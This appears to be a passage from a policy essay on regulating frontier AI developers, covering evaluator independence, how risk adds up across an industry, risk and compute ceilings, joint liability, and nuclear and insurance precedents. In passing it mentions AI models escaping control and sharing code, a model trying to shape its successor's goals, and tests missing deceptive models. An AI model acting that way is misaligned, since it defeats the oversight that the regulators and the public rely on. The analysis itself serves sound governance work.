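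An experiment in India shows how much the way auditors are paid can affect their honesty. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues studied 473 of these plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

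The July FRONTIER text contains some protection against lenient evaluators. The government would have to find that an evaluator was independent of the industry before licensing it. Evaluators would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer couldn't suppress an unfavourable one. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. But the largest developers would still choose their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did.

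The threat of losing a licence also works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the models that a strict evaluator approves have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those that a lenient evaluator approves have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict evaluator has a 90% chance of having had no catastrophe, and the lenient one has an 82% chance. A government that judged them only by results would probably see no difference before a catastrophe happened. To tell them apart, it would have to repeat a sample of their tests itself, which requires some of the expertise that private regulators were meant to supply.

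A government could copy the Gujarat experiment by assigning evaluators to developers at random and paying the evaluators from an industry levy. Evaluators would no longer compete for developers' favour, but they would also have less reason to work quickly and keep their prices low. The government could restore some of that pressure by giving more work to evaluators whose findings proved accurate when it repeated their tests.

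## Could the law limit the industry's total risk?

Suppose a licensing body refuses a license to every developer whose models would have more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Five developers each operate at exactly that limit. All five obey the law, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is about 4.9%.

If each of five developers has a 99% chance of getting through the year safely, and their risks are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. That leaves a 4.9% chance that at least one does not. Keeping the industry's total risk at 1% a year would limit each developer to about 0.2%. The total also grows with the number of companies and years. With ten developers at 1% each, the total risk is 9.6% a year, and with five at 1% each, it is nearly 40% over a decade.

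A common rule can't limit the industry's total risk, because it restricts what each company may do but not how many companies do it. Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". But it recommends that outside bodies judge whether each developer's safety argument is good enough. The leading bills in Congress would likewise have evaluators or officials examine developers and models one at a time. Under either approach, someone would still have to add up the results to estimate the total risk.

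### When the risks are connected

Real risks are rarely independent. Suppose half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a flaw in a training method that all five use, and the other half from causes specific to that developer. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 3%. If the shared flaw accounted for all of the risk, the chance would be only 1%, but all five companies' models would fail together, and nobody would have a sound one to help contain the damage.

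Assessors can share a mistake too. If they all rely on a test that models have learned to recognise, every estimate will be too low. If five developers each have a true risk of 5%, their combined risk is 23%.

Some risks from misuse overlap, since a terrorist who already has one helpful model might gain nothing from a second. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that this argument assumes the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gets no extra help from using both. They consider the first two assumptions questionable and the last unlikely.

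Loss-of-control risk is more likely to add up across developers. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk. Escaped models might also exchange code and strategies, so the combined risk could exceed the sum of the separate estimates if each assessor considered one company's model in isolation. In Gan's calibrated cases, where every developer creates its own hazard, the total hazard rises as developers join the race, even if each does less capability research.

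### Ten steps of 10%

The industry's total risk can also rise because companies compare new models with those already on the market. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Suppose the riskiest model on sale has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a regulator allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the last. The next model may have a risk of 1.1%, and the one after that 1.21%. After ten steps the risk is about 2.6%, or 1.1¹⁰ times the original. Five companies that each release two models a year could take those ten steps in one year. If all five then had models at the 2.6% level, their combined risk would be about 12%, even though every release stayed within the 10% limit.

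Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators use a stricter relative standard, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing practice. That rule stops each new train from being more dangerous than the last, but it doesn't limit the number of trains.

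The EU's Code of Practice for AI also uses a relative standard, though for a minor purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories don't have to publish summaries of their safety reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The word "similarly" allows small increases in risk. A regulator could prevent these from accumulating by comparing every new model with a baseline from a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, or by asking for an estimate of the total risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its rivals' models make its own contribution look small.

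### What bank supervisors learned

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis. Until then, they had mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. In *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), Markus Brunnermeier, Andrew Crockett and colleagues argued that a system of individually sound banks can still be unsound. A bank that sells bonds after a loss makes itself safer, but if every bank sells at once, prices fall and all of them lose more.

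Governments added several tools that deal with the banking system as a whole:

- New bodies, such as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council and the European Systemic Risk Board, watch for dangers that no single bank's accounts would reveal.
- When lending across the economy grows too fast, supervisors can make banks hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. They can release it in a downturn.
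- The largest and most connected banks must hold a further 1% to 3.5%, because their failure would do more damage.
- Supervisors test all the large banks against the same imaginary recession.

An AI regulator could adapt most of these. It could tighten its requirements whenever the whole industry sped up, and demand stronger safeguards from the developers whose models ran in the most hospitals and power stations. It could also ask all developers what would happen if a single technique defeated everyone's safeguards on the same day.

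But the analogy with bank regulation fails in an important way. Extra capital works because money can cover a bank's losses, and a central bank can lend more in an emergency, but no reserve can bring back people who die in an epidemic. Bank supervisors also have balance sheets and dozens of past crises to study, and even they don't cap the system's total risk. Their experience is a good reason to monitor the whole AI industry, but a regulator that wants to cap its total risk needs a different model.

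### A ceiling and its shares

Pollution law offers one. In 1990, Congress set out to limit the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. It had to make five decisions:

1. What to measure. Congress chose tons of sulphur dioxide from power plants, not dead fish or damaged forests.
2. How high to set the ceiling. From 2010 it was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the plants had emitted in 1980.
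3. How to divide it. Plants received most of their permits free, largely according to how much fuel they had burned in the past, and could trade them.
4. How to monitor it. Plants had to install devices that measured the gas in their chimneys.
5. What to do about an overrun. A plant that emitted more than its permits covered paid $2,000 for each extra ton, adjusted for inflation, and also gave up permits from a later year.

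A ceiling on the AI industry's total risk would have to come from a political judgement about how much danger the public should accept. Other industries have made such judgements. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts these figures with AI developers' thresholds, which usually describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to hurt anyone.

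Ziosi and colleagues also point out that developers' frameworks rarely explain how to combine different risks into one judgement. A single ceiling on combined risk would let a company offset a greater danger from biological weapons by reducing the danger from cyberattacks. Separate ceilings for each risk would prevent this.

A ceiling is of little use if it is too high. In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, governments handed out more permits than companies needed, and the permit price fell almost to zero. An undivided ceiling can also make a race worse. Until 1995, Alaska limited the total catch of halibut but let any boat take as much as it could before the season closed. By the early 1990s, boats were racing to catch most of a year's fish in two or three days, sometimes in dangerous weather. The season grew to about eight months once each boat owner had a share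 of the catch. AI developers would have the same reason to hurry if they had to compete for a common allowance before it ran out.

There are several ways to divide the ceiling:

- Equal shares are simple, but each new company reduces everyone else's. If a sixth developer joins five that share a total of 1%, each share falls from about 0.2% to 0.17%.
- An auction raises money that could pay for evaluators. However, it favours the richest company, which might buy shares just to keep them from its rivals.
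- Trading lets caution happen where it costs least. Suppose company A can cut its risk by 0.05 percentage points for $100 million, while company B would lose $500 million by doing so. A can sell B that part of its allowance for $300 million. Both are $200 million better off, and the total stays the same.

In the acid rain programme, a buyer knew that the seller had emitted less gas. If companies traded estimated risk, one company could sell another a reduction that existed only in an assessor's opinion, and neither would have a reason to question it. Trading could also concentrate most of the danger in one company. Trading is therefore much better suited to something countable, such as computing power.

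Developers' shares of the risk should also add up to less than the ceiling. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring a single AI system, divides a risk budget among the system's data, hardware and models. To guarantee that total risk stays within the budget, the budget must also cover any risk that the separate figures leave out. For an industry, that means reserving some of the allowed risk for dangers that arise when companies' models interact. According to the proposal, the total can also stay within budget when one part exceeds its share, because another may have used less than its own. A regulator therefore has to check each developer as well as the total.

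An overrun would be harder to correct for AI than for acid rain. A power plant can offset this year's excess by emitting less next year, but an AI company can't undo having exposed the public to too much danger. New evidence might also suddenly put every company over the limit, for example if researchers discovered that a standard test missed deceptive models. The law would need to specify in advance who must cut back, by how much and how soon.

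### Phosphorus in the Everglades

Florida has a real case like the lake shared by several farms. The Everglades Agricultural Area, south of Lake Okeechobee, is mostly sugar cane fields. Phosphorus washes off them into the Everglades, where it helps cattails crowd out the native sawgrass. The Everglades Forever Act of 1994 requires the farms together to release at least 25% less phosphorus than they would have in 1979–1988.

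As Florida Politics explains, officials measure the phosphorus in water leaving the area each year and compare it with that earlier period, adjusting for rainfall. Every farm needs a permit and must follow approved practices, such as applying fertiliser more precisely, but the state doesn't set a tonnage limit for each farm. If the area as a whole misses its target, the water district can use the farms' own readings to identify which must do more.

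The farms have beaten the target by a wide margin. Their phosphorus reductions have averaged 57% since 1996, according to Florida Politics, and reached 65% in the year to April 2026 (South Florida Water Management District, 2026). WLRN's *Environmentalists Call For Reduction Of Phosphorus Released South Of Lake Okeechobee* (2016) described a near-perfect history but reported that the farms were having trouble that year.

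Meeting the farms' target has not been enough to clean the water. The state also built wetlands that remove phosphorus before the water flows into the Everglades. In the year to April 2025, the farms' phosphorus reduction was 62%, but Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says* found that none of these wetlands fully met a two-part phosphorus standard that year. The water district replied in its *Everglades Stormwater Treatment Areas Quarterly Performance Update* (2026) that the standard took effect only on 1 May 2026 and that no wetland was violating it at the time of the update.

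So competing businesses can meet a shared target for decades without individual quotas. But the 25% target reflected what farms could achieve rather than how much phosphorus the Everglades could absorb, and farms may release more in wet years. An AI ceiling based on what developers found convenient could have the same fault. Florida can also test its water every year to see whether the policy is working, but nobody could check an AI ceiling that way, because several years without a catastrophe would prove very little.

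### Limits on risk, computing power or pace

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) makes the most direct proposal for AI. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access to each frontier company as its employees have. Each assessor would examine the company's safety case and estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid any company's average to exceed a cap.

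Gan took his figure of a 75% risk over an 18-month race from a worked example in which the safety-case regime reduces that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, that allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month. The group admits that this is enormous by the standards of aviation, but doubts that developers could easily keep the risk even that low during such rapid change.

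The total risk of 42% is correct for three companies over 18 months, but a monthly cap limits the rate at which companies take risks, not the total. If caution extended the period to 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of 60%. Adding two companies over 18 months would have the same effect. To limit the industry's total risk, the government would have to set that total first, then lower each company's monthly cap as the period lengthened or new developers arrived.

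The same group also proposes simpler limits on computing power and the models that companies may use for research. It would introduce the simplest measures first and move to risk estimates once the assessors were ready.

| What the law limits | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | No company may exceed 1% a month | Rewards anything that makes a model safer | Depends on assessors' judgement |
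| Computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors can check it against records | More chips and better algorithms weaken it |
| Pace | AI research may use only models that are at least nine months old | Slows progress most when AI is speeding it up most | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |

A cap on estimated risk gives a company the most useful incentives. If the company catches a model trying to shape its successor's goals, it can lower its estimated risk by withdrawing that model or by switching to a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. A limit on computing power doesn't reward either step. The AI Futures Project also expects a fixed share of computing power to provide most of its extra time early on, when models are less capable and the time is less valuable.

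On the other hand, a risk estimate is easier to abuse. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could push them to punish a developer it disliked. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that an estimate was biased, whereas a company that secretly trained a model on computers reserved for customers would leave much clearer evidence.

The computing example leaves 5% for research on capabilities. The group wants companies to publish almost all their safety research, so that a company that disguised capability research as safety work would have to share the results with its rivals. But a percentage limit still lets the total computing used for capability research grow as companies add chips. In Gan's model, developers' stock of chips doubles every six months, which would cancel out a tenfold cut in the research share, from 50% to 5%, in about 20 months. Gan's common rule on research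 shares also leaves the total unlimited.

An industry limit would instead fix the total number of operations that all developers could use for capability research each year. Even this limit would weaken as algorithms improved. In an example from Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall by two thirds every year to keep research constant.

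The nine-month rule is a much stricter version of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. It would also usually give the public access to a model before the developer used it to build the next one. Like the other two examples, though, it applies to each company separately, so its effect on total risk depends on how many companies there are.

### Can anyone measure the risk well enough?

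A regulator can accept a safety case on the strength of its argument, but arguments from several developers can't be added up to give a total risk. Dividing a ceiling on the industry's risk among developers requires numerical estimates, and those for catastrophic AI risk are poor. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves. For loss of control over AI, Ziosi and colleagues report that the relevant historical data don't exist, and a few years without an incident wouldn't supply them.

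Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) show what current methods can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to turn the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into common minimum standards. For misuse, it calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so the model adds $40 million.

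For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could put numbers into this formula, but many of the inputs are their own assumptions. They start with a yearly cybercrime cost of about $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their central assumptions, a developer could keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year only by limiting criminals' effective access to a capable model to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. They describe such percentages as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

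They had more success with thresholds that avoid estimating harm. Their lowest threshold for cyberattacks depends on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Developers would have to strengthen their safeguards once a model using a fixed amount of computing could complete the whole attack at a rate clearly above zero. No model before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. For automated AI research, they would watch for a model that broke the previous trend in the rate of progress. Outsiders can already check such thresholds, but no authority can yet enforce them across the industry. The thresholds are also common rules that apply to each company separately, so five companies could each cross the same one.

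Supporters of a limit can reply that governments often ration a proxy that is easier to measure than the harm itself. Congress limited tons of sulphur dioxide, and Florida limits phosphorus, without needing to predict what would happen to each lake or marsh. Leaving the industry without a ceiling doesn't avoid the uncertainty either, because the companies' separate decisions then determine the total risk.

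This reply is sound but incomplete, because AI has no proxy for risk as reliable as phosphorus. A ton of phosphorus has much the same effect whichever farm it comes from, whereas the same amount of computing power can produce a carefully tested model at one company and a recklessly developed one at another. Companies would also look for ways to get more capability out of each permitted computing operation.

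The measurement problem is therefore a strong objection to selling companies shares of a 1% risk, but a much weaker one to a ceiling on computing power for capability research. A regulator could set that ceiling, divide it among companies using a published formula and keep the common safety rules in force for every model. It could lower the ceiling when the assessors' estimates were alarming, without raising it merely because they were reassuring. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a trial in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research. Auditors would at least learn whether they could measure how companies use their computers, which enforcing any ceiling on research would require.

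## Can firms be made answerable for one another?

A ceiling on the industry's risk works only if somebody can measure that risk, or a good proxy for it, before anything goes wrong. Joint liability requires less measurement beforehand. Developers would have a reason to watch one another, like the farmers who share the bill for cleaning up a lake. Developers may also do this better than officials because they understand one another's technology.

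Joint liability is useful when a court can't tell whose carelessness caused a disaster, perhaps because criminals used three companies' models to plan an attack. It also helps when the company responsible would go bankrupt before paying its victims. If the court can identify that company and the company can pay, joint liability adds little to the ordinary duty of care.

### A third of the bill or all of it

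Suppose three companies contribute to a harm that no court can trace to any one of them. If none of them takes precautions, the harm will cost the public an average of $150 million a year. Each company can reduce that expected cost by $45 million by spending $20 million on precautions.

If the companies split the bill equally, they face a prisoner's dilemma. A company that spends $20 million on care saves only $15 million on its share, so it doesn't spend the money. Its rivals reason the same way, and each pays $50 million. Had all three taken care, each would have paid only $25 million, made up of $20 million for precautions and $5 million for its third of the remaining harm.

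If each company must pay the whole bill, spending $20 million saves it $45 million, so it takes care whatever the others do.

| Each company pays | What it saves by spending $20 million | Does it take care? | Harm that remains | Total the companies pay for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the harm | $15 million | No | $150 million | $150 million |
| All of the harm | $45 million | Yes | $15 million | $45 million |

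The drawback of the second arrangement is that the companies together pay three times the harm. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this problem is general. As Alpízar, Requate and Schram summarise his result in *Collective versus Random Fining* (2004), under fairly general conditions no scheme that balances its budget can make self-interested members of a team all do the efficient amount, so somebody outside the team has to keep the surplus. In the example, the victims would get $15 million and the treasury the other $30 million. If the treasury returned its share to the companies equally, each would again bear only a third of the harm and would stop taking care.

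Some American courts already apply joint liability in negligence cases, but it doesn't multiply the total that companies pay in this way, because victims can collect the whole sum only once. It protects the victims but leaves the companies' incentives closer to those in the first row.

Kathleen Segerson adapted Holmström's idea to water pollution in 1988. An agency can often measure the pollution in a river but not how much came from each farm. Under her scheme, every farm pays a tax on the river's pollution above a threshold, at a rate equal to the full damage from each extra unit. If pollution falls below the threshold, every farm receives a subsidy at the same rate. If the threshold is set at the level that careful farms would reach, they pay nothing as long as they are all careful. A tax on harm above $15 million would cost the three companies nothing if they all took care, but each would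 lose $45 million if it stopped taking care.

This works less well for AI, because an average harm of $15 million a year might mean no harm for decades and then a single enormous loss. Even careful companies could be unlucky, and each would then owe the full amount.

Splitting the bill can still work if the companies can bind one another. Each gains $15 million whenever a rival takes care, so all three would gain from a contract requiring everyone to take care. They would have to inspect one another and penalise anyone who broke the contract, which is the mutual policing that supporters of joint liability hope for.

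### Group penalties in the laboratory

Alpízar and his co-authors tested group fines in a game with 32 managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, who played in pairs, and two groups of students. Coffee mills pollute rivers, several often share one river, and the authorities can't afford to monitor each mill. In every round, each player chose how much pollution to remove, from zero to three units, at a rising cost. The regulator could see only the pair's total. It paid them a subsidy for what they removed and fined them if the total was less than four units.

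The game had two equilibria. Both players could remove two units and earn 74 points each, or both could remove one and earn 47 each. If one player removed only one unit while the other removed two, the first earned 72 points instead of 74, and the second earned only 32.

The pairs reached the outcome that theory predicts in 33% to 68% of cases, depending on the round, which was more often than any other outcome but much less often than the theory implies. When they missed it, managers tended to remove too much pollution and students too little. In another version, the regulator fined one player at random, regardless of fault. After allowing for the order of play, Alpízar and colleagues found that the students behaved much the same under both versions.

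In later tests of Segerson's schemes, players could talk to each other. Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006), in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, found that talking made fixed fines work better but led groups to cut pollution too far under taxes and subsidies. The example of the three companies suggests why groups might cut too far. When each company pays the full bill, a $45 million cut in harm saves the three a total of $135 million. If they can agree on a plan, they will accept any precaution that costs less than that, including a pause that costs them $100 million and prevents only $45 million of harm. A group penalty could therefore encourage the kind of collusion that antitrust law exists to prevent.

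*Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) found that group taxes brought emissions close to the best level for society when players could not communicate. Changing the tax threshold increased the waste from differences between players, but the study found no effect on average emissions. A group can therefore meet its target while some members do too much and others too little. *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* found in experiments that the mix of large and small firms significantly affected groups' decisions, although earlier theory implied that group taxes should work equally well for firms of any size. Frontier AI developers also vary in size, from Google to companies with a small fraction of its revenue.

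Laboratory experiments use small groups and low stakes, and nobody goes bankrupt. In *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy*, Kotchen and Segerson (2020) reviewed group policies for pollution and natural resources in real industries. They concluded that these policies work best when the penalties or rewards are strong and the group has, or can create, its own way to enforce cooperation. American nuclear operators set up their own system of enforcement after an accident.

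### Who pays for a nuclear accident?

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear power plants if one accident could ruin them. The Act caps their liability to the public and guarantees that money will be available up to that cap. Since 1975, all operators of large reactors have also had to help pay for serious accidents at one another's plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the two layers of the current arrangement in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. After a $10.5 billion accident, every owner would therefore pay about $105 million per reactor, even an owner on the other side of the country.

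The two layers come to about $16.3 billion, including a possible 5% surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If damages exceeded the limit, Congress would decide whether to provide more money. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims avoid a long dispute over fault.

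The industry has never had to use the shared layer. The costliest accident so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. They quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent.

Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site, the Congressional Research Service puts the limit at $47.8 billion.

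Price-Anderson is better at paying victims than at making operators watch one another. An owner with one reactor bears about 1% of the shared cost, compared with a third in the three-company example. Owners also pay equal shares whatever their safety records. In 1979 a reactor's owner could owe at most $5 million for someone else's accident. This liability can't have been the main reason for operators to police each other after Three Mile Island.

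### Hostages of each other

Nuclear companies feared that another accident might lead the public to demand that every reactor close, including the safe ones. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) recounts that the head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

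The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in 2011. INPO inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and one or two weeks writing the report. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection alone. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the operators did.

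INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades, a method one executive called "management by embarrassment". An executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. Only the plants with a 1 received public congratulations at the dinner.

INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential to encourage candor, a reason that also bears on AI. At first it sent them to the whole industry to shame poor performers, but its inspectors softened their language because the chief executives worried about the consequences. INPO's chief executive at the time said discussions became more candid after it began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Outsiders had to trust a process they couldn't see, although INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular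 plants.

Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure their own buildings and equipment through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, which means its customers own it. The mutual can look at INPO's grades and charges lower premiums for better ones. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO. No operator has left INPO, and one that did would have to prove that it had equivalent oversight and would probably lose its cover. Since the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each reactor site and only the mutual provides it, leaving INPO could put an operator in breach of federal rules.

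The most famous case began in December 1984, when INPO's inspectors started to report serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO wrote letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. To get the company to change, INPO needed both pressure from other operators and the regulator's power to close the plant.

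American nuclear plants became much more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The think tank CSIS published slides from about 2011 showing that automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant had fallen from seven a year in the 1980s to zero, and radiation exposure to a sixth of its earlier level. A 1996 study that Taylor and Wolak cite found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after the accident, most of all at the plants where it had been highest. One would expect this pattern if operators were putting pressure on the worst performers.

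But INPO wasn't solely responsible for the improvement. The NRC tightened its own oversight at the same time, better operators took over weaker plants, and state regulators began to reward companies for keeping reactors running. Every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. A plant can also run reliably and still be at risk of a rare disaster. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. INPO's regular inspections had missed the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

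Nuclear companies also had less to gain from carelessness than AI developers do. For roughly INPO's first 15 years, most were regional monopolies with government-regulated prices, so an operator couldn't take a neighbour's customers by neglecting safety. Many plants later began to sell power in competitive markets. Research published by LSE (2014) found that production then rose, and found no evidence that safety declined. This may be because a company loses so much revenue when its reactor is shut down, whereas an AI developer that skips a test usually keeps its revenue.

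### A fishing group with a dominant member

New England's fishing fleet has the closest thing to full joint liability among competitors. Since 2010, most boats that catch cod, haddock and flounder there have belonged to groups called sectors. The federal government gives each sector a yearly allowance for each kind of fish, based largely on its members' past catches, and the sector divides it among them. The government can hold any member liable if the sector exceeds its allowance, or if anyone in the sector misreports their catch or throws away fish they should have landed.

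Sectors therefore write their own contracts, hire managers to track every boat's catch, and can fine or expel members. A sector that needs a larger allowance for one kind of fish can lease it from another sector. Joining is voluntary, so a careful fisherman can choose partners he trusts or fish in a common pool under government rules.

The arrangement failed badly in New Bedford, Massachusetts. Carlos Rafael owned most of the boats in one sector, as well as the business that bought their fish, so he could falsify both the boats' reports and the buyer's. In 2017 he admitted misreporting nearly 800,000 pounds of fish and went to prison. The government then withdrew the whole sector's permission to operate, which kept its boats in port. The other members were supposed to police Rafael, but his share of the fleet left them with little power over him. A group of AI developers might likewise have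 little power over Google.

### Making rivals cover an unpaid bill

The nuclear and fishing schemes suggest several ways to make AI firms answerable for one another. Ben Gil Friedman's proposal comes closest to full joint liability. It is meant for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause, which lawyers call judgment-proof.

Suppose company C has $20 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but C can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. It would refuse to spend $300 million even on a precaution that removed the danger completely.

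In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the other developers pay the remaining $80 billion. C's own incentive would not change, but its rivals would now expect to lose $800 million a year because of C, a loss they would avoid if C took the precaution. They might threaten to stop sharing safety research with C, or might even pay the missing $100 million themselves. Friedman also hopes they would develop tools for controlling AI and give them away, because a rival's use of them would reduce everyone's exposure.

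The other companies' shares would depend on how risky each one was. Friedman suggests estimating this from a company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Those figures measure a company's size, not its care, so a developer that doubled its testing would still owe the same amount. Basing the shares on an inspector's grade, like INPO's, would reward care better.

C may also become more reckless if others cover its losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after C has lost everything. He adds that the public already bears C's unpaid losses, and that rivals who bear them instead will at least try to restrain C.

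His scheme is modeled on American states' guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of insolvent ones, and their record gives some reason for doubt. In *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found that property and casualty insurers made riskier investments after states set up these funds. The insurers had a financial reason to restrain one another but apparently didn't do it well enough. However, each had hundreds of competitors to watch, while frontier developers have only a few.

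The Future of Life Institute has already drafted a narrower proposal as a bill for state legislatures. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they had been careless. Catastrophic harm includes at least 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. All the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" would be jointly liable. If company A published a model's weights and company B modified them to make the model more capable, victims could collect full damages from A, which could then recover part of the money from B. The bill would therefore give A a strong reason to consider what others might do with its weights, but no reason to worry about a competitor's separate model. It also exempts businesses that only use the model, whereas the institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*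 (2026) would authorise joint liability across the AI value chain.

An industry compensation fund would collect money before a disaster instead of afterwards. The United States has one for oil spills, financed for many years largely by a tax of a few cents on each barrel. Such a fund pays victims quickly and doesn't depend on rivals staying solvent. But a flat tax gives a company no reason to be careful, since the rate is the same however safely it operates. A fund for AI would need to charge developers according to the results of independent inspections.

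### Insurance that inspects its customers

A fund that inspects its members and charges them by risk is much like a mutual insurer. The best analysis of this option for AI is Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which examines when insurance reduces harm instead of just spreading its cost. Trout works for a company that insures AI businesses, so he has a professional interest in the answer, although he reports that the company didn't fund the research.

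Insurance makes a company less careful because somebody else will pay, but an insurer can make the company more careful by inspecting it, charging more for dangerous conduct or refusing to cover it. Suppose a mutual insures developer A for $20 billion and thinks the chance of a claim is 1% a year. The premium, leaving out running costs, is $200 million. If the mutual's inspectors find weak safeguards and it doubles its estimate, the premium rises to $400 million, and A can save $200 million a year by fixing the safeguards.

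Trout thinks insurance is most useful for catastrophes that injure outsiders, because customers already impose some discipline on companies whose products fail them. He expects little help from ordinary insurers, because their policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and warlike acts. He therefore recommends a law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual. A single mutual would avoid the risk that insurers competing for customers may charge too little or inspect too leniently. The law would also forbid developers to use a pure captive, an insurer that belongs to the one company it covers.

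A mutual also creates joint liability with a known limit. If A's carelessness leads to a large claim, the other members' money helps pay it and their premiums rise, so they have a reason to vote for strict inspections. But they might prefer to keep everyone's premiums low and hope that no large claim comes, especially if years pass without one. A regulator would have to check the mutual's estimates of catastrophic risk, which are as uncertain as anyone else's.

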